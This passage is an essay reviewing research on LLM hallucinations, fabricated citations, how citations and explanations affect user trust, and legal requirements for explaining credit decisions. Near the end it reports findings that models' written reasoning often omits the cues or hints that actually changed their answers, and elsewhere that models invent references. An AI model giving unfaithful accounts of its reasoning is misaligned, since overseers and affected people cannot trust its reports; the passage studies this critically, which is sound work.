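Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, argues that scientists can draw reliable conclusions from generative models even though they can neither eliminate hallucinations nor trace them. They cannot eliminate hallucinations, Rathkopf says, because there are far too many possible outputs for any training data to show which ones are correct. For example, there are 10¹³⁰ possible amino acid sequences of length 100. Rathkopf adds that they cannot trace hallucinations because the models are too opaque for anyone to assign an error to a particular operation.

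Rathkopf therefore looks for reliability in the whole workflow, including the checks that scientists build around the model. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, sometimes gives a compact shape to part of a protein that has no fixed shape. Its developers reduced such errors through training but could not eliminate them. The system therefore produces many candidate structures and ranks them, partly by penalizing those with overlapping atoms. It also gives each part of the structure a confidence score, which the developers checked on proteins left out of the training data.

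The weather model SEEDS typically generates 512 forecasts, so a single physically impossible one has little effect on the overall result. This holds only if such errors are fairly rare and do not all skew the result in the same direction.

Both approaches can be adapted to references, either by looking up each one or by generating several answers and keeping the references that recur. Repetition is the weaker check, because a model can repeat the same error, as GPT-4 did when it credited an invented book to Hillier and Lieberman in all three sessions.

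Rathkopf adds that a reliable workflow requires mature knowledge of the subject. Publishers' records provide this knowledge for most academic papers, so a user can filter out fabricated references without knowing why the model wrote them. İlter's withdrawn results showed that the filter also needs testing.

The argument for reliability without explanation is therefore convincing, but the claims behind it are too strong. Kalai and colleagues described a simple system that never hallucinates because it declines every question it cannot look up or calculate. Anthropic's researchers partly traced a false citation to particular features, and the model declined to answer when they suppressed those features. Chen and colleagues' evidence for citation neurons is weaker.

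Rathkopf's own definition of hallucination also requires some tracing of where an error came from. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, collected 333 definitions and found little agreement among them. Rathkopf's has three conditions: the output misrepresents its subject, nobody introduced the error deliberately as a simplification, and the error comes from the model's own activity, not from its training data or input. If a model copied a fabricated reference from a published paper, the reference would not count as a hallucination. To apply the definition, one would have to find out whether the fabrication was already in the training data, whereas one can find out that the reference is false just by looking it up.

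A filter also helps developers less than an explanation would, because a list of rejected references does not show which remedy to try. If the model invents references because its training rewards guessing, developers can change the reward. If it has mixed up records of several papers, giving it a database might work better.

### Sources instead of explanations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) notes that systems built on language models often use citations to make their answers explainable. Schneider likewise wants explanations to help users verify an output. Citations appeal because a reader can open a source and check the claim without trusting the model's account of itself, which Sarkar argues is not an explanation.

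This works when the source exists and the reader only wants to know whether the claim is true. Even then, a source that supports a claim may have had no part in producing it. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT wrote the answer, and software then searched Google for pages relevant to it.

A reader cannot check a claim against an invented source. A search for the Lindqvist paper finds nothing, so the paper cannot support the claim that naps help people remember vocabulary, but the claim could still be true. The search also does not show where the claim came from or why the model cited a nonexistent paper for it.

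Requiring a closed-book model to support every claim with a citation can lead it to fabricate references, because it has more opportunities to invent one. Citations are a reasonable substitute for an explanation only if the system retrieves real documents, or checks that each cited document exists before showing the citation to the user. The user still has to check whether the document supports the claim.

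### What readers do with citations

Ding and colleagues tested how citations affect trust. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one or five. Some saw relevant citations, while others saw links chosen at random from those given for earlier participants' questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for factors such as age and education, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. According to the abstract, even random citations increased trust, but these figures put the increase over no citations at only about 0.13 points, roughly one standard error.

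The drop for random citations is also hard to interpret. Participants saw only numbers in brackets unless they moved the mouse over them to see the web address. They did this for 9.8% of the answers with citations, and in the rest, random and relevant citations looked the same. Trust in the random citations that people checked averaged 7.55. That drop is too small, and involves too few answers, to account for the difference. The two groups may instead have contained people who tend to give different ratings.

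The low rate of checking is the more useful result. Fewer than half of the participants who saw citations checked any, even though checking meant only moving a mouse over a number, which takes much less effort than reading a source. Trust in later answers also did not fall significantly after participants checked a random citation.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment in which 4,927 American adults rated answers from Google's AI Overviews. Adding references increased trust, and the increase was no smaller when the references were hallucinated, broken or otherwise invalid. The answers were to nine set questions on public issues, so participants may have had less reason to check the sources than someone writing a paper. The result still suggests that an invented reference can make an answer more convincing.

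Li and Aral also tested a general explanation of how AI search works, which mentioned its pros and cons and described how web results reduce hallucinations. On average, it had no effect on trust, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. Such an explanation does not help anyone identify a particular false reference.

Sources do help some readers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that broken links and disreputable sources made some participants less confident in ChatGPT's answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarizes the same study as finding that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

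### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Palod and colleagues tested explanations of answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Their participants had finished high school but generally could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and each of the other four also saw one type of explanation: the model's reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

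| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table supports this only for one-sided arguments. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers than people who saw no explanation, and nearly the same number of wrong ones. They judged answers correctly as often as the group that saw both sides.

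Presenting both sides is still promising, because the group that saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the lead of 7.3 percentage points over the group that saw no explanation is about one standard error.

Participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written that argument after the answer was finished, so it could not have been a record of how the first model reached the answer. An explanation that people find helpful can therefore be unfaithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

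None of these experiments tested whether an explanation helps readers catch an invented paper. Arguments for and against the nap reference could mislead readers if the argument in favor described other invented work by the same authors. A search result such as "no match in four databases" would probably be more useful, though it would not explain why the model wrote the reference.

### When the law requires reasons

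A bank that refuses a loan has to explain the decision, even if its system is reliable. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) cites two American laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, that set requirements for notifying people of adverse decisions and giving reasons for certain credit decisions. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) connects Europe's General Data Protection Regulation with "meaningful information" and the ability to contest a decision. The paper also mentions counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result.

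These duties call for a contrastive explanation with an obvious foil, since the applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it. In the earlier example, the applicant would have got the loan if they had missed no payments, or if their debt had been ordinary. The bank can state both facts without describing the rest of the model.

Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argue that current methods cannot meet the legal requirements when a financial system uses a language model. They examined six regulatory frameworks from Europe, the United States and Asia, as well as international banking rules, and give three main reasons:

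- Computing exact Shapley values for every token takes too many runs.
- LIME can rank the features differently each time someone runs it on the same input.
- Models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer.

The objection about computation is weak for credit decisions, because the bank can treat each field of an application as one feature. The applicant needs to know about debt or missed payments, not individual tokens. If an application has ten fields written in 200 tokens, there are only 1,024 subsets of fields, compared with about 10⁶⁰ subsets of tokens. Sampling can reduce the computation further. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) used SHAP to compare language models with a conventional model on loan data, and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) provides an efficient version of SHAP for language models that classify financial data.

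LIME's instability is a more serious problem, because two applicants with identical records could receive different reasons. Using more samples would reduce the variation. A bank could also avoid LIME and directly test whether changing one field reverses the decision, provided the model always gives the same decision for the same application.

Guo and colleagues make their strongest argument about written reasoning. They rely on an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which only one of 426 explanations mentioned the cue that had biased the answer. The models in that experiment are old, but newer reasoning models also omitted most of the hints that had changed their answers. Before a bank sends a customer the model's own account of a decision, it should change details of the application and check whether the decision changes as the account implies.

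Their general conclusion therefore does not hold for a system that only accepts or refuses loans, since that system is a classifier even if it contains a language model. It is more convincing for financial advice, which they also examine, because the output is free text and there is no single alternative to compare it with. Calculating attributions does not prove that they are faithful, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a reason to test the effect of each change directly.

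The law may also require a justification, which shows whether there were good grounds for a decision, rather than an explanation of what led to it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that AI decisions should be justifiable, and that technical details do not give credit applicants knowledge they can act on. A bank could accurately explain that its model refused somebody because of their postcode without justifying the refusal.

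Suppose a language model writes the refusal letter and cites a lending rule that does not exist. An accurate account of how much income, debt and missed payments each contributed to the refusal would not justify the rule, and the applicant could not look the rule up to contest the decision. The bank would have to remove the rule and state the real grounds for the refusal, but it could do that without finding out why the model invented it.
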